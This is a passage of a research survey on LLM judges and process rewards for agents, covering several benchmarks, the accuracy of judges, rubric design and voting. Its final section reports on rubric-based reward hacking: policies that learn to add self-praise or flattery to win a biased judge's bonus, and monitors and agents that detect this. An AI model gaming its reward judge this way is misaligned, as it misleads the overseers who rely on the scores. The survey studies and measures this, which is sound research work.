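| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, extended reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

On step labels alone, the best judge of early 2026 agreed with the annotators nearly as well as another group of people did. The judge scored 81.6%, and the people scored 84% without suggestions, although they labelled only a sample of the trajectories.

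Most of the other judges did much worse than their scores suggest. The benchmark's statistics imply that about 63% of all steps are labelled +1, so a program that approved every step would score about 63%. At least eight of the eleven Qwen and Llama models scored lower than that. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are good, at most three of the 20 judges scored higher than such a program would. A judge scores lower than the program only if the good steps it rejects outnumber the other steps it labels correctly.

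The first-error figure also overstates how well the judges locate errors, because it includes trajectories with no errors. If 350 of the 1,000 trajectories had no errors and the best judge cleared all of them, it would have located the first error in 308 of the other 650, or 47%. The paper also doesn't report how often two people agree on the first error, so it's hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to mistakes by the judge.

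Extended reasoning raised Gemini's first-error score by 10.8 points but its step-label score by only 3.3. It doesn't always help, since GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did worse than the Chat version on both multi-turn sources, BFCL and τ²-Bench.

### A compensation offer that two judges misread

One τ²-Bench conversation in the paper's appendix shows why the two scores can disagree. A customer called Mei Brown complains about a delayed flight and says she is a Gold member. The agent asks for her details and confirms the delay. In step 7 it tells her that, "as a Gold member", she can have a $50 travel certificate once it has changed her booking. It doesn't look up her record until step 9, and the record lists her as a regular member. The agent then points out the discrepancy, asks for proof, and eventually transfers her to a human representative.

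The annotators gave step 7 a −1 because the agent had accepted her claim without checking it. They gave the other seven agent messages +1.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview approved all eight steps. It commented that the agent had correctly stated the $50 policy in step 7, so it checked the amount but missed the condition attached to it. GPT-5.2 caught that mistake but also gave −1 to steps 11, 13 and 15. Gemini therefore has the better step score, with seven matching labels out of eight to GPT-5.2's five, even though it missed the only error. A developer looking for faults would prefer GPT-5.2's labels here.

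GPT-5.2's extra objections also show how the rule about dependent steps can spread one questionable judgement to a later step. GPT-5.2 rejected the transfer in step 13 as unnecessary, although the customer had asked the agent to escalate her complaint. It then rejected step 15, the message announcing the transfer, as procedurally correct but dependent on step 13.

Step 11 is less clear-cut. The paper says that GPT-5.2 mistook a request for information for a promise of compensation. But in that message the agent tells the customer that the policy allows a $50 certificate after a change or cancellation, while her membership is still unconfirmed. A strict reader could reasonably share GPT-5.2's concern, and people may disagree about this step too.

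### Approval and exploration

Gemini's mistake was the more typical one. In AgentProcessBench's close analysis of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, both gave +1 too often, whatever the true label was. This bias was stronger in the Qwen model and was the main reason for its lower score.

Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps. What the agent later does with a search result may determine whether the search was useful exploration or a wasted turn. The paper's summary emphasizes confusion between neutral steps and errors, but its detailed results show that judges most often mistook neutral steps for good ones. These mistakes have little direct effect on the overall score because only about 5% of steps are neutral, but training on such labels would still reward useless steps.

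Some judges are too strict rather than too lenient. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports results on CUARewardBench, in which annotators marked important good and bad actions by agents operating desktop software. Qwen2.5-VL-72B approved 85.2% of the good actions but caught only 33.5% of the bad ones. The newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, with reasoning, approved only 63.2% of the good actions but caught 80.5% of the bad ones. Their overall accuracies, 60.7% and 71.4%, don't show that the first judge errs more often by approving bad actions and the second by rejecting good ones, so the two would steer an agent's training differently.

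### Judges trained since March

All of these judges date from early 2026 or earlier. Training on the human labels can help. When the team rewarded a model for matching the labels on 800 trajectories, its step score on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. But each task has five trajectories, so the model may have trained on other attempts at the test tasks unless the team split the data by task.

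Human labels are expensive, so Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a judge without them. The judge reasons about an attempt, labels each step and predicts whether the final result is right. Its reward depends only on that prediction. They hoped that checking the steps would help the judge predict the result, so that training would improve both the labels and the predictions.

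With a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model, this raised the first-error score on the agent benchmark from 43.7% to 49.1%. On ProcessBench, the mathematical test, the same method took the model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues give an inequality that helps explain the difference:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information about the true step labels $Y$ that the judge's reasoning $Z$ adds to its internal representation $R$ of the attempt. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before it reasons, and $H_b(P_e)$ grows with the error rate $P_e$ of its predictions, as long as they are better than chance. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the judge knew every step label. In mathematics that term is close to zero, because a solution with only valid steps nearly always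 has the right answer. An agent can make a mistake and still succeed, so its outcome is weaker evidence about its steps.

An 8B model's first-error score rose by a similar amount, from 41.5% to 46.0%. But *AgentProcessBench* had reported 46.0% for a model of the same name with no extra training. If the two papers used the same model, changing the test setup affected the score as much as the training did. These results cover only small judges, so they don't show how well the frontier models of autumn 2026 would do.

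### Weak agents that stop early

The share of good steps can make a poor agent look better than it is. Of the five models that produced the trajectories, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of good steps. AgentProcessBench traces this to early stopping. On hard tasks, Qwen3-4B tended to give up soon after making a mistake, while other agents kept working and received a −1 for every step that depended on their mistake.

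The same effect could distort training. Suppose an agent has taken two good steps and then made an error, so its labels are +1, +1 and −1. If it stops now, the sum is 1 and the mean is 0.33. Say that continuing takes three more steps, all of which get +1 if it recovers and −1 if it doesn't:

| Choice | Sum of labels | Mean label |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the error | 1 | 0.33 |
| Continue and recover | 4 | 0.67 |
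| Continue and fail | −2 | −0.33 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum should continue only if its chance of recovering is above 50%. If it is trained to maximise the mean, or the share of good steps, the threshold is 67%. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for completing the task lowers the threshold for the sum to 43%. Nobody trained the five agents on these labels, so the labels did not cause Qwen3-4B's behaviour, but training on them would give a policy an incentive to behave the same way.

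Stopping is sometimes right, for instance when another attempt could delete more of the user's files. The share of good steps doesn't show whether stopping was right, so a developer also needs to see whether the agent finished the task. For this reason, *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), which measures both how agents work and whether they succeed, considers step counts alongside outcomes.

### Choosing the best of eight attempts

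Step labels may still help to choose among finished attempts. The team tested this on GAIA, with eight attempts at each task and four ways for a judge to choose one:

- take the first attempt that the judge thinks succeeded;
- take the attempt with the most +1 steps;
- take the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps;
- keep the attempts that the judge thinks succeeded, then choose among them by their step labels.

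The published percentages all fit a set of 53 tasks, so the table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Judge | Outcome verdict | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 | Outcome, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

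Step labels did better than outcome verdicts for the two Qwen judges and worse for the other three, which were better at judging outcomes. Combining step labels with outcome verdicts solved more tasks than outcome verdicts alone for all five judges, but only one more for two of them.

A majority vote over the eight answers, with no judge, solved 26 tasks. Only Gemini and DeepSeek with reasoning beat that by more than one task. At least one of the eight answers was right on 41 tasks, and even the best selector chose a wrong answer on seven of those.

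For all five judges, choosing by the share of good steps worked better than choosing by the number of good steps. This result doesn't contradict the worry about early stopping, because no agent here had trained on the labels.

The team also tried dropping the rule about dependent steps, so that judges assessed each step on its own. With the combined method, DeepSeek rose from 26 tasks to 28, DeepSeek with reasoning fell from 34 to 27, and Gemini fell from 31 to 28. The rule probably helps because it makes the share of good steps reflect how early an attempt went wrong and whether it recovered. But it can also multiply a judge's false alarms, as it did in GPT-5.2's labels for the airline conversation. That may be why DeepSeek without reasoning did slightly better when the rule was dropped. Only the seven-task drop is large enough to suggest a real effect, and it comes from a single set of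 53 tasks.

### ToolPRMBench asks for a choice between two actions

A judge that guides an agent during a task may only need to pick the best of the available actions, as Web-Shepherd does, rather than give each one an absolute label. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, January 2026) tested judges this way on 984 decisions by tool-using agents. The judge is given the history, the tool descriptions, one correct action and one plausible wrong one, so guessing is right half the time. Because the judge must reject one action, the test can't show whether it would approve too many.

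Some of the wrong actions come from a model that took over for a single step of a correct solution. Others come from complete failed runs, in which a language model found the first error and proposed a correction. Three other models then checked the pairs of wrong and correct actions. People agreed with the checked labels in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

In one example, an agent is copying files into another folder. Its copy command works only inside the current folder, so the correct action is to change folder first. The wrong action passes the file paths straight to the command, as a programmer normally would, so a judge has to read the tool's description to see the problem.

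The table shows the percentage of correct choices for each of the four collections of tasks:

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, 4B | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Web-Shepherd scored high on its own web-browsing test but did no better than guessing on AgentProcessBench. Its ability to judge clicks didn't carry over to other tools.

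ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average. Li and colleagues trained this small judge by reinforcement learning on other examples from BFCL and ToolSandbox. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, without which it averages 76.0%, compared with about 84.5% for GPT-5 and 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the BFCL column, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the wrong action more often than the right one, which is odd because both belonged to the panel that checked the labels. The panel had to say whether the supposedly correct action was better than the other, whereas the test shuffled the two. If the panel could tell which action was supposed to be correct, that may have influenced its answers, and some labels could be wrong. Alternatively, the judges may share a tendency to choose actions that look natural but break a tool's rules, as in the copying example.

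Li and colleagues also had the judges choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher AgentProcessBench scores generally brought larger gains, while those that scored below 50% often made the agent worse than it was without a judge.

### Finding where a research run went wrong

Longer tasks make the first error much harder to find. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 attempts at difficult research questions in June. They divided each attempt into spans, groups of consecutive actions with one purpose, such as checking a source. Two language models flagged possible errors, and two experts checked these against the whole record. The resulting test, TELBench, contains 1,000 of the attempts, with about 12 spans each.

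Given the question and the spans, four judges found the first error in 10.3% to 15.7% of trajectories. Picking one of 12 spans at random would find it about 8% of the time. On the 400 hardest trajectories, the judges found it in 1.75% to 8.5%.

These figures are far below the 65.8% from *AgentProcessBench*, but the tests differ in more than difficulty. Every TELBench trajectory contains an error, so a judge can't earn credit by recognizing an error-free one. Wang and colleagues also selected trajectories with a lot of harmless exploration to distract the judge. The judges were lenient here too. GPT-5.4 found the most errors of the four, but still missed about two-thirds of the errors in the easier trajectories and three-quarters in the harder ones.

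In one attempt, most plain judges flagged a visible contradiction but missed the early commitment to an answer that led to it. The agent had to identify a snooker match from clues, one of which concerned the year the losing player turned professional. In the first span, it settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking the other clues. Several spans later, it used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao won that final.

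The experts marked four of the eight spans as errors. They didn't mark the spans in which the agent gathered facts about the wrong match or looked up its referee, though these would probably also have got −1 under the rule about dependent steps. Whether a step counts as bad therefore depends partly on the labelling convention, and a judge trained on one set of labels could score lower on the other without being any worse at spotting mistakes.

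Wang and colleagues built DRIFT, a method that tracks the agent's claims through the whole attempt. It lists each claim, where it first appears and which later spans rely on it. It then checks each claim against the record and marks the spans where the agent relied on an unsupported or contradicted one. With two of the four models, DRIFT marked exactly the right spans in the snooker attempt. Across the test, it raised first-error accuracy to between 19.9% and 24.1%, so it still missed at least three-quarters of first errors. With GPT-5.4, it used about three times as many tokens as a plain judge.

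The experts' labels also suggest where a judge should look most closely. Only 2.9% of search spans contained errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent settled on a candidate and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. A judge that approved every search would be right about 97% of them but could still miss most of the errors. Checking only the final answers would also miss some, since 36.9% of the successful attempts contained at least one error.

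The judges produced these weak results even though they could read the whole attempt. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* reports that methods for tracing a coding agent's failure to a particular step rely heavily on evidence from later in the run. A judge that scores each action before the agent sees the result, as ARCO's does, lacks that evidence.

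## RuVerBench, a test of whether judges can verify a written criterion

A user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key from a configuration file. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention that rule. It refuses, but tells the user that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. A judge must decide whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because the agent revealed no secret, but the right answer is no because the agent paraphrased the rule.

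This example is condensed from a real case in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), which introduced RuVerBench in June. The benchmark has 2,458 output-criterion pairs, each with a human yes-or-no label. The judge only has to decide whether an output meets one stated requirement, rather than give every step an overall label as in AgentProcessBench.

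RuVerBench applies its criteria to whole outputs, not single steps, so it is closest to what the judges in *SWE-TRACE* and DRACO do when they assess a finished attempt. Many of the coding criteria still concern how the agent worked, such as whether it read a file before editing it.

### Where the criteria and labels come from

Of the pairs, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens. For these, the judge sees the question and the final report. The other 843 concern coding trajectories, which average about 49,400 tokens, and the judge sees the whole trajectory.

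The criteria in the coding half come from *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents follow all the instructions they are given. GPT-5.1 attempted each task 16 times, drafted yes-or-no checks from the records and merged them into one list, which people and a model then reviewed. Peng and colleagues describe their source criteria as written by people, which isn't quite right for this half. In a later human audit, over 95% of the sampled checks were objective and decidable from the evidence.

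For RuVerBench, a hired team and an internal group each labelled every pair without seeing the other's labels. They counted a criterion as met only if the record contained evidence for it, so a plan to run the tests didn't count as running them. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

In the coding half, 698 criteria are met and 145 are not. A judge that approved everything would be right 83% of the time, so RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy:

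$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria judged met}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria judged unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

The judge that approves everything gets 50%. Peng and colleagues calculate this figure for each of four categories of criteria and average the four.

### Close to people on reports, less reliable on trajectories

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for seven of the 18 judges. The last two columns are categories within the coding half.

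| Judge | Reports | Coding | Tool use | Project and system rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
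| People | 94.49 | 90.50 | – | – |

A different judge did best in each half of the test, and each did about as well as people. Results on reports were also a poor guide to results on trajectories. For example, Qwen3.5-27B was within five points of the best judge on reports but more than 15 points behind on coding.

The figures for people are averages of two groups of annotators. On coding, the hired team scored 94.76% and the internal group 86.24%, so GPT-5.4 falls between them. The comparison also favours people, because any label the two groups agreed on became the official one. When both groups made the same mistake, they were scored as correct, and any judge that gave the right label was scored as wrong.

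Small differences between judges on coding mean little because so few of the criteria are unmet. If the 145 unmet criteria are spread evenly over the categories, about 16 concern tool use, and one verdict on any of these changes a judge's coding score by 0.8 points. GPT-5.4 may also have a slight advantage from judging criteria that an earlier model in its family drafted.

Criteria about tool use and about project and system rules were the hardest for most judges. The median score across all 18 judges was about 76% in each of these categories, compared with 81% for criteria about the task itself and 81% for those about planning. The two best coding judges were exceptions. GPT-5.4 did worst on the task criteria, and Gemini did worst on the planning criteria.

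*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, found a similar weakness. Its judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files the agent read, but had trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout, which required tracking every action across a long log. Judges can do better on other kinds of agent. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, the judge and the annotators agreed on 95.7% of criteria.

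### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues examined the strongest judges' mistakes and found two common kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, one criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into a single parameterized test. GPT-5.4 marked the criterion as met because the agent had done this for some tests, but it missed others that were still repetitive.

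In the second, the judge adds a requirement. One report met its criterion by describing the filters GitHub uses to catch copied public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report for not calling the filters a necessary safeguard. The judge can also replace the criterion with a different standard. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

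GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often enforced conditions that didn't apply, but lenient on reports, where it tended to accept near-matches.

Some disagreements may come from the criterion's wording. In one trajectory, the agent created a file and then edited it without opening it first. The annotators marked the rule about reading before editing as broken, while Gemini marked it as kept because the agent already had the file's contents. The annotators applied the rule literally, but Gemini's interpretation fits the rule's likely purpose, which is to stop an agent from overwriting content it hasn't read. Stating whether the rule covers newly created files would have prevented this disagreement.

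### What makes a criterion checkable

Before building the benchmark, Peng and colleagues audited 300 of the source criteria and found that most could be checked directly. The main problem was criteria with no fixed reference, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a source or date. They removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The reasons for removal suggest three rules.

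A criterion should contain one condition. If it contains two and the agent meets only one, neither yes nor no describes the result. *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, has the same rule for its expert authors.

A criterion should also specify what the judge compares the output with. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for any winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. The better version lists the three winners, so the judge doesn't have to remember them or look them up.

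Finally, the record must contain the evidence, such as the output of the test command for a criterion about passing tests.

Take the invented bug from earlier, in which a report tool leaves out the last day of every month. A poor criterion for the repair would be:

> The agent follows the latest project rules and tests its fix properly.

This combines two requirements, doesn't identify a version of the rules, and leaves "properly" to the judge's taste. A checkable criterion for the testing half would be:

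> After the agent's last edit to `filters.py`, the record shows the output of a test run that includes `test_filters.py`.

Whether the tests passed is a second criterion. Each project rule also needs its own criterion, with the rule quoted from the copy supplied with the task. The wording allows the agent to run the whole test suite instead of the one file. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts needless rigidity as a defect too, because an agent can do the job well and still fail on an arbitrary detail.

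Rules that apply only in some situations need a stated trigger. Unclear triggers were one of the main faults in the small share of checks that failed OctoBench's audit, and they make it easier for a judge to enforce conditions that don't apply, a mistake GPT-5.4 made. For example, a judge applying "The agent asks before deleting a file" could fail an agent that never deleted anything. Rewording the criterion as "If the agent deletes a file, it asks the user first" lets the judge skip it when no file was deleted.

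Better criteria can greatly improve a judge's results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes roughly half of its gain in agreement with people to rubric design, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. It also recommends writing the rubric from the task alone, in a separate call from the scoring. When one call did both, the model wrote criteria to suit what the agent had done. This could also happen with ARCO.

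RuVerBench's scores apply to criteria that have passed its filter. ARCO and DRACO write new criteria throughout training, and nobody removes the ambiguous ones, so their judges probably make more mistakes than these scores suggest.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

A judge with 90% balanced accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it reports a fault. As an illustration, take 50 steps of which one is harmful, and a judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless steps. It can be expected to flag 0.9 of the one harmful step and 10% of the other 49:

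| | Steps | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 49 | 4.9 |
| Total | 50 | 5.8 |

Only 0.9 of the 5.8 alarms are correct, or about 16%. If $x$ is the share of harmful steps, $a$ the chance that the judge flags a harmful one and $b$ the chance that it flags a harmless one, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{ax}{ax + b(1-x)}$$

For half of its alarms to be correct, the judge could flag at most 0.9 of the 49 harmless steps on average, so it would have to be right on about 98% of them.

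The effect is smaller when faults are common. In RuVerBench's coding labels, 17% of the criteria are unmet, so a judge that was right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones would be correct in about 65% of its alarms. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real judge tested at a fault rate in between, with violations in 8.3% of the test set. The judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, and 32% of its alarms were correct.

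They still recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge, because it doesn't depend on how common the faults are and it shows how well the judge can detect a difference between two agents. The share of steps that a judge flags is

$$y = ax + b(1-x)$$

so a real difference between two agents shrinks by the factor $a-b$. In the illustration this is 0.8. If training halves the harmful steps from 2% to 1%, the share of flagged steps falls only from 11.6% to 10.8%. The average score hardly moves, although the agent has become twice as safe.

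A developer can tolerate false alarms if a person reviews every alarm. But if every alarm automatically lowers the reward, about five in six penalties fall on harmless steps. Training then discourages whatever those steps have in common, which may be something useful, such as editing configuration files.

### How the judge is asked

Peng and colleagues tested six of the judges in different ways on a fifth of the benchmark. In one experiment, they changed the prompt. In a strict version, they told the judge to pass a criterion only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely, and in a flexible version, they told it to accept equivalent wording.

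On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. Another part of the reason may be that the judges and annotators had different instructions. The annotators failed a criterion whenever the evidence was insufficient. The standard coding prompt told the judge to fail it if the agent clearly broke the rule or didn't follow it when it applied, but didn't say how to grade unclear cases. The strict prompt removes this difference, which would help a lenient judge but could make a strict one worse.

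These results are rough because a fifth of the coding half is only about 169 criteria. If the mix of labels is the same as in the full half, only about four of those would be unmet criteria about tool use, and changing one verdict among those four would move a judge's overall score by about three points.

Judging several criteria in one call had a much larger effect. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy on coding, in points, for five of the six judges.

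| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 | +6.6 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 | −15.4 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 | −21.7 |

On reports, no judge lost more than 6.5 points, and Qwen3.5-27B gained slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the trajectories, where the evidence for each criterion is scattered over many tool calls. But a loss of 30 points takes a good judge almost down to guessing, which seems like a large effect for a few extra questions. Formatting mistakes may explain some of the loss, because the program assigned random verdicts when it couldn't parse a reply, and a long structured reply has more room for such mistakes.

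Judging each criterion in a separate call is expensive. An OctoBench task has about 33 criteria, so separate calls on an average RuVerBench trajectory take about 1.6 million input tokens, compared with about 50,000 for a single call. The coding prompt puts the trajectory before the criterion, so a provider that caches the trajectory could charge much less. The choice matters less on short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, and the main findings were the same either way.

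RuVerBench tests only yes-or-no verdicts, and the most accurate verdicts don't always train the best policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score medical and scientific answers from 0 to 10 instead. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with this scale in all four settings, yet policies trained on its scores did better than those trained on its yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores separated answers that had tied under yes-or-no verdicts. The evaluation used a larger model from the same family as the judge, which could have favoured policies that learned the judge's preferences.

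### Which errors voting can remove

A judge's answer varies from call to call, so developers often ask the same question several times and take the majority. If one call is right with probability $p$ and the calls are independent, a majority of $k$ calls (with $k$ odd) is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

For two values of $p$, this gives:

| Chance that one call is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
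|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Voting helps when the judge usually gets a criterion right, but if the judge usually misreads it, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely.

Most of the gains from majority voting in RuVerBench came from the first three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, 4.3 points on coding with five votes. On reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time.

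Using different models should help more, since they may not misread the same criteria. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, which they call surprisingly low. The overlap is still higher than chance would produce. If two judges were each wrong on about 7% of the report criteria and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the criteria that at least one got wrong.

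Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this dependence on choices between two responses. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Five small open models, each given two different prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to these three made the panel more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

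Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with judges that apply rubrics to short texts. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. The language models still repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. No panel clearly beat the best single judge in any of their tests.

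Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Ding and colleagues called OctoBench's judging reliable because three judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, but judges that make the same mistakes would also produce similar rankings.

The effect on rare faults can be large. In the illustration with 50 steps, a developer might act only when a second, equally accurate judge also raises an alarm. If the two judges' errors are independent, this leaves 0.81 true alarms and 0.49 false ones, so 62% of the alarms are correct. If both judges make exactly the same mistakes, the share of correct alarms stays at 16%. To find out which case applies, the developer needs to compare the judges' mistakes on a sample of steps with trusted labels.

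## Models that learned to please a rubric judge

A mistake that barely lowers a judge's test score can ruin a training run. Suppose one answer in 500 is an empty phrase that the judge always passes. On a test set, this lowers the judge's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. In training, a policy that writes 256 answers per step will produce the phrase about once every two steps. The phrase earns a high reward each time, so the policy writes it more often. Eventually it may make up most of the answers, and the same judge would then be wrong most of the time.

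Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y,\mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric. $B$ is the judge's bias, the extra credit it gives for features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls.

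Noise and bias both count as mistakes when a judge is tested, but they affect training differently. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10% of answers. One errs at random, so its mistakes slow learning but mostly cancel out over many training steps. The other always passes bad answers that praise themselves, so its mistakes all push the policy towards self-praise. Bias can do harm only if it differs between answers to the same question. A judge that adds 0.3 to every score changes nothing, because the training program subtracts the average score of the answers to that question.

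### Planting a bias and watching it spread

Wang and colleagues introduced one known bias at a time, because nobody can observe true quality directly and a real judge has many biases at once. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge built on the same model added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total. They used the score without the bonus as a proxy for true quality, so they did not measure any biases that Qwen3.5-27B already had.

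They tried four features on two kinds of task, and in six of the eight combinations the policy learned to collect the bonus. In the table, the onset is the training step by which the scores with and without the bonus had moved apart and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers, both being required. The last column gives the trained policy's result on a separate benchmark, IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for medicine.

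| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical answers | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical answers | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

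Training without any bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six biased runs did worse than training without a bonus, and four left the policy worse than it was before training. The other two, on medical answers, still improved it a little. The problem is easy to overlook because a policy can exploit its judge and still improve.

The odds ratio covers the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in failed ones. Features with higher values generally took hold earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work they accompanied. There were only six runs, though, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how often the policy produced a feature to begin with. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two combinations in which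 nothing happened.

They also tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset of the exploitation from the training logs, which contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for a feature that had become common, and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version came within 16 training steps of the reference onset in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the run with the format bias, which spread slowly because the format was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The policy exploited the judge in all six, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

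### A weak judge and a stronger one

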